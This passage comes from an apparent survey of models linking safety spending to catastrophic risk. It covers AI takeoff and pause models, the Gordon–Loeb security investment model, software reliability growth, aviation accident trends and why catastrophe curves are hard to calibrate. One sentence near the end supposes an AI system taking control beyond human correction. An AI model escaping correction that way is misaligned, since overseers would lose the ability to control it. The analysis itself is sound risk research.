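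To turn this into a value for σ, he treats the regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. Safety research continues at the usual share, computing power stops growing, and development then resumes exactly as it would have gone. The value of σ has to satisfy

h(0)·(1 − e^(−12σ))/σ + ln 4·e^(−12σ) = −ln(1 − 0.40).

The first term is the hazard during the pause, which is only 0.018 because the first systems carry a risk of 0.00235 per month. The second is the full-speed cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.386, multiplied by the reduction from a year of extra knowledge. The right-hand side, 0.511, is the cumulative hazard that gives a 40 percent probability. The solution is σ = 0.086, so a month of research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

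The value of σ depends directly on the judgement of how far the pause lowers the risk. It would be 0.117 if the pause lowered the risk to 30 percent, and 0.060 if only to 50 percent. When Gan starts from a risk of 25 percent instead of 75, he assumes that the pause lowers it to 10 percent. This cuts the hazard by the same proportion, so σ doesn't change.

Assigning the 40 percent risk to a pause could overstate how productive safety research is. The value of σ is fitted as if the entire fall from 75 to 40 percent came from knowledge, but a government that caps risk would also stop companies from using systems that fail their assessments, which reduces danger even if nobody learns anything. Gan acknowledges that assigning it this way is a modelling choice and that it makes safety research productive.

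The judgement also concerns extra time at an unchanged safety share, so it provides no evidence about the effect of extra computing power. That effect depends on the two weights of one half in the formula for y(s), which are assumed. If nine tenths of the learning needed no dedicated computing, the same σ would fit the judgement, but tripling the safety share would speed up learning by only about 7 percent instead of 37.

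### What a safety budget buys

Gan then asks how far a regulator could lower the risk while limiting the loss to the laboratory's customers, who would otherwise use some of the computing power. In the main case, customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. Capability research keeps its usual half of the computing power, so progress does not slow.

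With a constant safety share, this sacrifice lets the laboratory devote 14.8 percent of its computing power to safety research, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Varying the share over time lowers the probability to 51 percent with the same loss to customers. The laboratory starts with more than a third of its computing power in safety research, then reduces the share step by step until it is back at 5 percent halfway up the capability scale. Early research protects against almost all of the hazard, and customers lose less when computing power is diverted early because the laboratory then has less of it and weaker systems to offer.

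The same approach lowers a 25 percent risk to 14 percent, a 10 percent risk to 5.3 percent, and a 5 percent risk to 2.6 percent. Gan does not present these figures as estimates, and they are also uncertain because σ is uncertain. If the pause had lowered the risk to 30 or 50 percent instead of 40, the policy that now leaves a 51 percent risk would leave 43 or 58 percent.

Larger sacrifices reduce the risk further. In the middle column of the table, capability research continues at full speed. In the last column, the laboratory can slow it, and customers can use all the computing power freed once development is complete.

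| Customer services given up | Risk with development at full speed | Risk if the laboratory can also slow development |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% |

At full speed, the risk levels off near 30 percent. Under a constant share, the largest of these sacrifices would leave customers with only 4 percent of the computing power, so almost none remains to move into safety. The formula e^(−S) sets no minimum risk above zero, but a fixed development schedule limits how much knowledge a laboratory can build up in time, which creates an effective minimum.

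### Months that money cannot replace

Extra computing power speeds up learning very little, so extra time does more to reduce the risk. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing laboratories that complete the takeoff period in 18 months. Requiring each laboratory to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety lowers the risk from 75 to 54 percent. A common limit on capability research that stretches the period to 69 months lowers the risk to 4 percent, even though the safety share stays at 5 percent. At that share, 18 months of research produce about 1.6 units of knowledge, which leave 21 percent of the final hazard, while 69 months produce 5.9 units, which leave about 0.3 percent.

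*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses the limit on learning to test whether a government can keep two promises at once: that the hazard will never exceed about 0.05 per month, and that no level of capability will arrive more than a year late. Without any safety research, the final systems would have a hazard 57 times the permitted level, so the laboratory must halve it 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole reduction takes 17.2 months.

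That fits into the 30 months available, but only if safety research is about as productive as the calibration implies. If its productivity is less than 57 percent of the fitted value, no allocation of computing power makes it possible to keep both promises. More money would not help, because the calculation already assumes that everything goes to safety research.

Gan shows that a feasible plan exists if productivity is at least 69 percent of the fitted value. Under this plan, the laboratory spends the first year on safety research alone. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original development path with an eighth of it and use the rest for more safety research. Customers would receive nothing for 30 months. At the lowest productivity for which the plan works, the risk is 8 percent.

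Both calculations depend on Gan's assumption that learning responds to the share of computing power, not the amount. Gan also tries a version in which the part of learning that uses computing grows with the square root of total installed computing power. The risk at full speed is then 59 percent instead of 75, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers it to 35 percent instead of 58. A laboratory that could run many useful safety experiments in parallel would be closer to this version than to the baseline, which better fits a laboratory whose researchers must wait for each result before choosing the next experiment.

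### When to pause

A pause lets safety research continue while capability stands still. If development afterwards follows the same path as before, the reduction in cumulative hazard from a short pause is, per month,

σ·y(s)·(hazard still ahead) − (current monthly risk).

At the start of the takeoff period, with the usual safety share, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The value falls as development proceeds, because less hazard lies ahead and the systems already in use become more dangerous. It turns negative at month 15.9, and from then on a pause would raise the risk even with safety research continuing.

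*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* takes this comparison between safety gained and danger endured from Damon Binder's 2021 model of when to deploy advanced AI and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper on the best timing for superintelligence. It also reports that Bostrom has a version with several phases, where a later pause can be worth more because stronger systems make safety research more productive.

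Computing power accumulates during a pause as well, if companies keep installing chips. A laboratory that stops for a year resumes with four times as much, so it spends fewer months at each of the later, more dangerous levels. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even when safety research produces nothing. This result holds only if the risk of advancing depends on how far capability moves, not on how fast. If rushed progress is more dangerous, the stockpile of chips could make the pause harmful, and Bostrom lists such a stockpile among the ways a pause can backfire.

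Growing computing power also makes an international pause harder to maintain. In the example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country that is six months behind needs a year to catch up with a rival that has stopped. After two years of a joint pause, growing computing power has cut the catch-up time to 5.7 months, so each side has less time to respond if the other secretly resumes. Countries can sustain the agreement for 18.9 months in this example, or 25.5 months if both carry out verified safety research during the pause.

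### Knowledge that goes out of date

Safety methods developed for one generation of AI may not work on the next. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* represents this by letting knowledge fade as capability rises:

dS/dt = σ(F)·y(s) − d·(dF/dt)·S.

If d is ln 2, half of a laboratory's initial knowledge survives to the end of the takeoff period, and about 71 percent survives to the halfway point.

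Gan compares starting a 12-month pause immediately with starting it at the best later date. During the pause, all the computing power for capability research moves to safety. The risk without a pause is 75 percent in every case.

| Productivity of safety research | Knowledge surviving to the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
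| Constant | 100% | 0 | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Triples with capability | 100% | 0 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Constant | 50% | 2.1 | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| Triples with capability | 50% | 9.2 | 30.2% | 27.1% |

When half of the knowledge fades, the risk after an immediate pause roughly doubles, to about 30 percent. This increase is much larger than the three percentage points the laboratory can gain by choosing a better date. Delaying the pause helps noticeably only if safety research also becomes more productive. The laboratory then learns more during the pause, and the knowledge has less time to go out of date before the most dangerous systems arrive.

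In this equation, knowledge fades only when capability advances, so a laboratory that pauses loses none. In practice, a laboratory can also lose knowledge while capability stays constant, for instance when experienced researchers leave. If each month it loses 5 percent of the stock and adds 0.086, the stock levels off at about 1.7, where losses equal additions. The hazard then never falls by more than 82 percent, however long the work continues.

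Whether safety knowledge lasts can decide whether long-run survival is possible. Suppose a technology has stopped advancing and would carry a hazard of 1 percent a month without safety knowledge. If knowledge lasts, research that adds 0.086 to the stock each month makes the hazard fall exponentially. The cumulative hazard over all time is then 0.01/0.086, or 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 11 percent. If 5 percent of the knowledge disappears each month, the hazard settles at about 0.18 percent a month and catastrophe is eventually certain. Continued research then only maintains the existing protection, as yearly spending on guards or inspections does.

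Gan's baseline assumes that the danger ends when development is complete, perhaps because AI that is still under control helps to make its successors safe. If the monthly risk from the final systems continued instead, it would start at 0.60 and fall only as further research added knowledge. The hazard after completion would add up to about 7, five times the hazard during the takeoff period. The probability of catastrophe would be 99.98 percent at full speed and still 99.25 percent with a safety share of 14.5 percent. The headline fall from 75 to 51 percent therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the danger ends when development does.

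### Safety research that speeds up capability

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. For example, a method that makes a system follow instructions reliably also makes that system more useful for further research. Development then moves faster, so safety knowledge has less time to accumulate before AI reaches each new level of capability.

Gan tests this by assuming that each unit of computing power spent on safety also advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit spent on capability research. The effect is small. With a safety share of 14.5 percent, development runs about 2 percent faster and finishes about six days earlier, and the risk rises from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. Customers also lose less, because better systems reach them sooner.

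The result is small because of the numbers he chose. Capability research already uses half of the computing power, so a fifth of the extra safety computing adds little to it. Progress also rises only with the square root of computing, which reduces the effect further. He also assumes that the spillover is spread evenly over all safety work. A single discovery that greatly accelerated capability research would do more harm than this average implies, particularly if competitors copied it.

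Spillovers also make the safety share hard to verify. Gan notes that telling safety research from capability research is harder than measuring total computing power. A laboratory could meet a required share by relabelling work it would have done anyway, which would raise the recorded share without increasing safety knowledge.

### Competing laboratories

When laboratories compete, the amount of safety knowledge depends on their incentives as well as on the technology. In the three-laboratory model, Gan assumes that a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them hope to gain. Each laboratory therefore bears only part of the danger its own speed creates, but gets the full benefit of a better chance at the commercial prize. Each puts half of its computing power into capability research, and all three have less time to learn. If one slows down alone, the others slow down by less, so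 the risk falls much less than it would under a common rule.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending more on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays the firm's arrival at AGI. Firms make this division only once, so the risk depends on how they split their resources rather than on a stock of safety knowledge that builds up over time.

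In models where knowledge accumulates, delay can itself make AI safer, because learning continues even if nobody increases the safety share. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, delay is instead a disadvantage that a firm accepts when it puts resources into safety.

They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed, which raises the risk. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk on one side of a critical market size and lowers it on the other. Above that size, firms race even though they would expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. A subsidy that would increase safety knowledge in a single laboratory could therefore raise the risk in an industry where firms can spend the money on speed.

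## Curves fitted where failures are counted: security breaches, software faults and accidents

Researchers who study computer break-ins, software crashes and plane accidents use the same curves as the models of catastrophe. These events happen often enough to be counted, so the researchers can test the curves against records.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

Much of the economics of computer security builds on the model in Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). A firm holds information, such as a list of customers. An attack occurs with probability t. Without extra security spending, the attack succeeds with probability v, the vulnerability, and a successful attack costs the firm λ. The firm cannot change t, so Gordon and Loeb combine it with the loss as L = tλ. The expected loss without extra spending is then vL.

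Spending z lowers the probability that an attack succeeds from v to S(z, v). The firm gains [v − S(z, v)]·L and pays z. Gordon and Loeb apply the usual stopping rule to two functions:

S₁ = v/(αz + 1)^β

S₂ = v^(αz + 1)

The first is the shifted power law, with b equal to 1/α. The second is an exponential, because v^(αz + 1) equals v·e^(−kz) with k = α·ln(1/v). Its effectiveness parameter, k, falls towards zero as the vulnerability, v, approaches 1. Initially, a dollar removes a 69 times smaller fraction of the risk when v is 0.99 than when it is 0.5.

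The choice of function can reverse the advice on whether to spend. Gordon and Loeb give an example with α at 0.00001 per dollar and L at $400,000. Under the first function, with β at 1, spending is worthwhile at any vulnerability above 0.25, and the best amount rises with vulnerability. Under the second, spending is worthwhile only at vulnerabilities between about 0.1 and 0.7. A firm with a vulnerability of 0.9 should therefore spend about $90,000 under the first function and nothing under the second.

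Gordon and Loeb defend the second function with the example of a firm trying to sell one of its divisions. So many people know about the sale that keeping it secret may cost more than it is worth. This example is plausible, but it doesn't show that highly vulnerable systems in general are expensive to protect.

### The 37 percent limit and its exceptions

The best-known result of the model is that a firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of its expected loss. For an exponential curve, the proof is short. The firm stops when k·v·e^(−kz)·L = 1, which gives z = ln(kvL)/k. Writing y for kvL, the best spending as a share of the expected loss is

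z/(vL) = ln(y)/y.

This share reaches its maximum of 1/e when y equals e. At that point kz is 1 and spending has removed 63 percent of the risk. Recommended spending in Jones's model peaked at the same point.

For the power law, the largest share of its expected loss that a firm should spend is (β/(β + 1))^(β+1). This is 25 percent when β is 1 and rises towards 37 percent as β grows. Most firms should spend less than this maximum. In the example above, a firm with a β of 1 and a vulnerability of 0.5 has an expected loss of $200,000 and should spend $41,421, or 21 percent of that loss.

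Gordon and Loeb did not know whether the limit applied to every curve with diminishing returns. *SECAdvisor* (2023), a paper about a planning tool, cites a later proof that it holds whenever the logarithm of S is a convex function of spending. Under this condition, each further dollar removes no larger a fraction of the remaining risk than the one before. The exponential curve is the borderline case because that fraction stays constant.

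The reason is as follows. Let S* be the remaining probability at the best level of spending, z*. The stopping rule says that the last dollar removes a fraction 1/(L·S*) of the remaining risk. Every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction, so ln(v/S*) is at least z*/(L·S*). Rearranging gives

z* ≤ L·S*·ln(v/S*),

and the right-hand side is never larger than vL/e, whatever S* is.

The limit fails when later dollars remove larger fractions of what remains. The first counterexamples came from the economist Kjell Hausken, but as Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, points out, they departed considerably from the original assumptions. One was an S-shaped curve, on which returns increase at first. Willemson found counterexamples in which returns diminish throughout. He uses

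S = v·(1 − z/b)^k,

which reaches zero when spending reaches b. Some threats can be removed entirely, he argues, so a curve should be able to reach zero. The largest share of the expected loss worth spending on this curve is ((k − 1)/k)^(k−1).

| Curve | Largest share of expected loss worth spending |
|---|---|
| Shifted power law, β = 1 | 25% |
| Shifted power law, β = 3 | 32% |
| Exponential | 37% |
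| Willemson's curve, k = 3 | 44% |
| Willemson's curve, k = 2 | 50% |
| Willemson's curve, k = 1.1 | 79% |

As k approaches 1, the curve becomes a straight line and the share of the expected loss worth spending approaches 100 percent. If $990,000 would remove a threat with an expected loss of $1 million, and every dollar up to that point reduced the risk equally, the firm should spend the full $990,000. Gordon and Loeb also require the curve's second derivative to be continuous, which rules out values of k up to 2 and keeps the share below 50 percent. Willemson sees no practical reason for that requirement.

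Real security spending can exceed the limit for other reasons. Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm already has some security staff and equipment and so faces no new fixed costs. A fixed cost would add directly to the share the firm may have to spend. They also hold the number of attacks constant, although an attacker can respond to the defender. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) also lets the attacker choose how much to invest, and finds that the defender should then spend substantially more than in Gordon and Loeb's model.

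More broadly, Willemson complains that nobody has a reason to believe either of the original functions describes any real system. Checking whether one does requires data.

### What firms' records show

In *Calibration of the Gordon-Loeb Models for the Probability of Security Breaches*, Naldi and Flamini (2017) call estimating the parameters "an elusive issue". They propose fitting the curves by least squares to what firms spend on security and what breaches cost them, but few firms publish either figure.

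Liu, Tanaka and Matsuura (2008), in *Empirical-Analysis Methodology for Information-Security Investment and Its Application to Reliable Survey*, tested the investment model on a survey of Japanese firms, using computer viruses as the threat, and found only weak support for it. The results for specific practices were clearer, with virus incidents significantly rarer in firms that combined technical defences, a security policy and staff training in both 2002 and 2003. Iidaka, Hanamura and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Information Security Measures*, likewise found that filtering web content and restricting which storage devices and computers people could carry in and out lowered the probability of infection. These findings can help a firm choose security measures, but they don't show how risk changes with spending.

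Simple comparisons can even get the direction of an effect wrong. *Empirical Analysis on Information Security Countermeasures of Japanese Internet Service Providers* (Takemura, Osajima and Kawano, 2008) surveyed 63 providers and found that those with more security systems had more incidents, while those that trained their staff in security had fewer. The first finding probably reflects firms buying protection after an attack, or because they are attractive targets. In *SoK*, a review of attempts to quantify cyber risk, Woods and Böhme warn that simple statistical relationships between security and harm produce spurious results for this kind of reason.

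Gandal, Moore and colleagues make the most careful attempt to get around the problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. They used an official survey that asked Israeli businesses about 20 security measures and any attacks they had dealt with in the past year. The raw data again showed more incidents at firms with more measures. But the government had issued security guidance in 2017, at least two years before the incidents in the survey. Of the 993 firms that knew about the guidance, 384 said they had fully implemented it. Gandal and colleagues use this answer to isolate the measures firms adopted before the attacks.

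Once they do this, the effect changes sign. For the firms most at risk, adopting six basic measures, including two-factor authentication and regular updates, lowers the estimated probability of an incident from 80 to 42 percent. This cuts the cumulative hazard by about two thirds, from 1.61 to 0.54. For a similar group of large firms, going from 13 measures to 18 lowers the estimated probability from 81 to 58 percent.

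The estimate depends on a small difference between two groups. Firms that had implemented the guidance had 15.8 measures on average and a 42 percent chance of an incident, compared with 14.7 measures and 49 percent for the rest. If the measures explain the whole gap, each one lowers the chance of an incident by about 6 percentage points, before any adjustment for firm size and type. Firms that follow government guidance are probably more careful in other ways, which would make the measures look more effective than they are. But the survey counts attempted attacks that a firm had to handle, and vigilant firms notice more of those, which would make the measures look less effective.

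Even if the estimate is right, it gives the effect of the number of security measures adopted, not of the money spent on them. The four probabilities also come from a statistical model that assumes a curve shape, so they can't show whether the true curve is exponential, a power law or something else. More than two decades after Gordon and Loeb proposed their functions, the best evidence shows that security measures work but gives little indication of how quickly returns diminish.

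### Counting software faults

Software testing provides better records. A tester runs a program, notes the time of each failure, and has the fault repaired before continuing. Testing time stands in for spending, and the failure rate for the hazard rate.

The computer scientists Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto proposed a model in 1979 in which a program starts with a limited number of faults, a on average, all equally easy to find. The expected number of failures after testing for a time τ is

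a·(1 − e^(−bτ)),

where b is the rate at which testing finds each fault. The total levels off at a, and the failure rate, ab·e^(−bτ), falls exponentially.

In 1984, Okumoto and John Musa of Bell Laboratories proposed an alternative based on the idea that the faults people run into most often are found first. Each repair then lowers the failure rate by less than the one before. If the rate starts at r and every repair cuts it by the same fraction, the expected number of failures is

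(1/θ)·ln(1 + rθτ),

where θ sets the size of that fraction. This total never levels off. The failure rate is r/(1 + rθτ), which is the shifted power law with an exponent of one. The two models therefore differ in the same way as the exponential and power-law curves for catastrophe.

Musa also published failure records from many projects. One of the most widely used lists 136 failures of a command-and-control system during 88,682 seconds of running time. Suppose a tester had stopped after the 80th failure, at 20,567 seconds, and fitted both models by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed failures most probable. The two fitted curves are never more than about four failures apart up to that point, and the record is only three or four times as probable under the logarithmic model, but their forecasts are very different.

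| Running time (seconds) | Exponential model | Logarithmic model | Recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,089 | 54 | 55 | 50 |
| 20,567 (end of the data used) | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 42,015 | 97 | 108 | 100 |
| 88,682 | 102 | 139 | 136 |

The exponential model predicts 22 more failures over the program's entire future, but 56 more occurred by the end of the record. The two models' forecasts of the failure rate differ even more. By the end of the record, the exponential model predicts one failure every 29 hours and the logarithmic model one every 35 minutes. The last 16 failures came about 34 minutes apart on average.

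When the running time had doubled, the tester could easily have chosen the worse model. The exponential forecast was then 3 failures too low, while the logarithmic one was 8 too high. Later, the exponential forecast fell far below the actual count.

The models can fit past failures similarly but predict different numbers of future ones, because the faults found so far are mostly those that cause frequent failures. A program with 22 faults left produces almost the same early record as one with hundreds of faults that each cause failures very rarely. When both models are refitted to all 136 failures, the record is about a thousand times as probable under the logarithmic model as under the exponential model. Their predictions still differ: the exponential model predicts 7 more failures ever, while the logarithmic model predicts 29 in another equal amount of testing.

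One record cannot show that the logarithmic model is better in general. Alan Wood, in *Predicting Software Reliability* (1996), had good results with the exponential model on software at Tandem Computers. Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood found in 1986 that competing models could give very different predictions from the same data. They recommend checking how well each model has predicted later failures in the project at hand, rather than looking for the best model overall. This check requires a steady supply of failures.

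### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation regulators expect a failure that could bring down an airliner to be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than one in a billion per flight hour. Two 1993 papers explain why nobody can establish such a rate for software by testing it: *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli.

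If a program fails at a constant rate r, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). To rule out a rate of one in a billion per hour with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs this chance to be 5 percent or lower, so T must be at least 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 34 years, and the test would have to start again after any repair, because the earlier hours were run on a different program.

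Littlewood and Strigini also ask what someone should believe after seeing no failures. If that person starts with no information about the failure rate, a program that has run for b hours without failing has a probability of

b/(b + x)

of surviving another x hours. This is again the shifted power law with an exponent of one. A program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. After a perfect year, the chance of a failure on the next ten-hour flight is about 0.1 percent, more than 100,000 times what the regulators want.

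People can be more confident than this if they have other evidence, such as a mathematical proof that part of the program is correct or a good record with similar programs. But their confidence then comes mainly from that evidence, and the testing adds little. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that no available kind of evidence can support a claim of one in a billion for complex software.

Finding and fixing faults for longer doesn't solve the problem either, because returns diminish quickly. In the same 136-failure record, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of testing. After 120 failures and 56,485 seconds, it was 896 seconds, so nearly nine times as much testing had made the program only about three times as reliable.

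Butler and Finelli argue that having separate teams write several versions of a program, and combining the outputs by vote, would not shorten testing, because nobody could verify that the versions fail independently. If three versions each failed once in a thousand hours and their failures were independent, all three would fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours, and testers could measure the individual rates in months. But verifying independence means testing for joint failures that rare, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

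An experiment reported by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986 also provides evidence against independence. Twenty-seven programmers separately wrote versions of the same program. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. The programmers had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. The correlated failures described earlier for layered defences are therefore a practical concern.

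### Safer flights

Commercial aviation has one of the longest accident records of any industry. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, 2024) measures the risk that a passenger boarding a flight anywhere in the world will die in an accident or attack.

| Period | One death per | Deaths per 10 million boardings |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings | 28.6 |
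| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 13.3 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 7.7 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 3.7 |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 1.3 |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 0.7 |

The risk of air travel has roughly halved every decade, which fits an exponential curve. It shows no sign of a floor yet, although many people in 1990 might reasonably have expected one. *Know the Risk* (2003), by Romney Duffey and John Saull, proposes a saturating form for accidents in aviation and other industries, with the rate falling exponentially towards a minimum as experience accumulates. Any such minimum for air travel must be below the latest figure.

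The shape of the curve depends on whether risk is plotted against time or experience. The average fall in the table, about 7.7 percent a year, can be read as an exponential decline over time. If the total number of flights ever made grows by 5 percent a year, the same record is also a power law in experience, with an exponent of about 1.5. Under the power law, the risk would not keep halving every decade if air traffic stopped growing. The two interpretations can't be distinguished from the accident record alone, because time and experience increased together.

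Neither axis measures spending. Airlines and governments spent heavily on safety, but much else changed over the same half century. Jet engines became more reliable, for commercial reasons as well as for safety. Aircraft gained systems that warn pilots about terrain and nearby planes, navigation and weather forecasts improved, and crews began to train in simulators. Some of these changes also saved fuel or time, so nobody can say how much of their cost was spending on safety. Attributing the whole improvement to safety budgets would overstate their effect.

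Many of the improvements followed accidents. After an airliner hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, American regulators required large passenger aircraft to carry ground-proximity warning systems. Investigators could study what had gone wrong, and the industry could apply what they learned to later flights.

### From frequent failures to unprecedented ones

Results that depend only on the shape of a curve apply to catastrophes as well. In Jones's baseline, for example, removing all of the removable risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP, and the 37 percent limit lowers the most that society should spend from that amount to about 0.22 years of GDP in total. Gordon and Loeb note that a floor does not affect their limit, provided that the limit is applied to the removable part of the loss. The limit gives no guidance if the risk follows an S-curve, or if a known sum would remove it completely.

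The reversed correlation in the security data is also likely to appear with catastrophes, because governments and laboratories spend more on safety when they believe the danger is growing. We should therefore expect danger and spending to rise together even if the spending works well. Aschenbrenner relies on historical trends of this kind to infer that consumption raises risk faster than safety effort lowers it, and the same objection applies.

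The numerical values do not carry over to catastrophic risk. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model, partly because they assume the firm cares only about the average outcome. An effectiveness parameter estimated from computer virus infections describes the antivirus software and staff training at the firms studied, and there is no reason for it to match the effect of vaccine research or arms control.

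The methods for choosing between curves are the hardest part to apply to catastrophes. A software tester can compare each model's forecast with the next failure, and an airline can learn from a crash and keep flying, but a society cannot learn from an event that ends it. The best substitute is to count smaller events that could have led to a catastrophe, such as laboratory leaks and false alarms of a missile attack. These happen often enough to show whether precautions reduce them, but counting them does not show how often one would get past every remaining defence.

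## Why the curve for catastrophes is hard to calibrate

Calibrating a curve requires some knowledge of how likely the catastrophe is, how much society spends on preventing it, and how the risk responds to that spending. Records alone provide none of this for an event that has never happened.

### An empty record

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. None has happened, so, as they point out, nobody can estimate the risk from long-run frequencies. The absence of catastrophes still rules out very high rates. Roughly 80 years have passed since the first nuclear weapons. If the hazard rate is a constant h per year, the chance of no catastrophe in 80 years is e^(−80h), which is below 5 percent when h is above 3.75 percent (ln 20 / 80). We can therefore reject higher rates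 with 95 percent confidence.

The estimates people use are far below that limit. For nuclear war between the United States and Russia, Shulman and Thornley cite an aggregate of expert forecasts of 0.38 percent a year. They also cite Martin Hellman, who puts the risk from crises like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year. The chance of 80 years without such a war is 98 percent at the bottom of Hellman's range and 67 percent at the top. The absence of such a war since 1945 is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely under the lowest rate as under the highest, even though the highest is 25 times the lowest.

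The effect of a safety programme is even harder to detect. Suppose the hazard was 1 percent a year for the first 40 years, and safety work then halved it for the next 40. The chance of no catastrophe in those 80 years is 55 percent, compared with 45 percent if the work had no effect. To detect a halving reliably, we would need about 50 catastrophes before the programme and 25 after it, which at these rates would take about 5,000 years of records for each period.

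Survivors also see a biased sample. If a thousand civilisations each faced a 3.75 percent yearly chance of extinction, about 50 would last 80 years. Historians in those 50 would find no extinction in their records, and neither would historians in a perfectly safe civilisation. Philosophers disagree about how much people can infer from their own survival. The limit of 3.75 percent holds if survival is ordinary evidence, but if it is no evidence at all, because nobody could have observed the alternative, the record sets no limit on the risk of extinction. The problem is smaller for catastrophes as Shulman and Thornley define them, since an event that killed 5 billion people would leave about 3 billion to record it.

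Shulman and Thornley fall back on near misses, statistical extrapolation and trends in technology. These help to estimate the size of the risk, but not how it would change with a larger safety budget. For AI, *The Economics of p(doom)* adds that trial and error is not possible, because people could no longer correct a system that had taken control.

### Parameters that appear only as a product

Even someone who could measure the risk exactly would learn little about the shape of the curve from small programmes. When spending is low, e^(−αNx) is close to 1 − αNx, so Jones's curve is nearly a straight line:

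δ(x) ≈ δ0 − αNφδ0·x.

The curve's slope is −αNφδ0, so spending that is highly effective against a small removable share of the risk can give the same slope as less effective spending against a larger share.

For example, in Jones's baseline, φ is 0.5 and ξ, the fraction of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, is 0.50. Raising φ to 0.8 and lowering ξ to 0.35 changes the initial slope by no more than 1 percent. The table gives the percentage of the whole risk that spending removes in each case.

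| Total spending (years of GDP) | φ = 0.5, ξ = 0.50 | φ = 0.8, ξ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.345% | 0.344% |
| 0.1 | 3.35% | 3.37% |
| 1 | 25% | 28% |
| 3 | 44% | 58% |
| 10 | 50% | 79% |

One percent of a year's GDP is almost $300 billion in the United States. With a baseline risk of 1 percent, the residual risks on the two curves after spending that much differ by about 0.000015 percentage points. The curves separate clearly only after society has spent more than a year's GDP, but the choice of curve affects the best budget from the start. At a baseline risk of 10 percent, and with the cost counted in all ten years, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year on the first curve and 21.8 percent on the second.

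Small programmes that measured the initial slope accurately could still show whether the first dollar is worth spending, though not when to stop. This is because α, φ and δ0 again appear only as a product in the condition that Jones derives for spending nothing. If the true curve is S-shaped, however, even an accurate slope would not settle whether to spend, because the return on the first dollar is then a poor guide to the return on later spending.

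Other curves have the same problem. Near zero spending, the shifted power law has a slope of −aδ0/b, so evidence from small programmes cannot separate the exponent a from b, the protection that existed before any deliberate spending. A model with more parameters needs even more evidence. Gan fits the productivity of safety research to a single judgement, and warns that matching that judgement does not validate his assumptions about the hazard or the returns to safety computing.

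### A baseline that already includes safety work

Nobody can observe the baseline risk, δ0, of a technology whose developers already take precautions. For instance, Gan reports that Anthropic says in the registration statement for its share offering that it has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of models so that safety measures could keep up. Nobody knows how the same models would have behaved without any safety work.

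Published risk estimates don't fill the gap, because most are forecasts of what will actually happen. A forecaster who expects governments and companies to respond to a danger gives a lower number than one who expects them to do nothing. Jones defines δ0 as the risk without mitigation, but he supports his range for it partly with a survey that asked researchers how large the existential risk from AI is. Their answers presumably account for whatever safety work they expected.

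The estimate from Shulman and Thornley has a similar ambiguity. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's figures for the next hundred years, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Combining these gives about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. In a footnote, they consider whether this decade is safer than later ones, since the most dangerous technology may be more than ten years away, but they argue that society will probably be better prepared by then, which at least partly offsets the added danger. Their baseline therefore depends on a guess about future preparation, and they then estimate how much additional preparation would lower it.

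Two people can give the same estimate of the risk of catastrophe but disagree about how much safety work reduces it. One may think the risk would be 50 percent without safety work and expect the work to remove nine tenths of it. The other may think the risk is 5 percent with or without safety work. Both will answer 5 percent in a survey, although only the first has any reason to fund more safety work.

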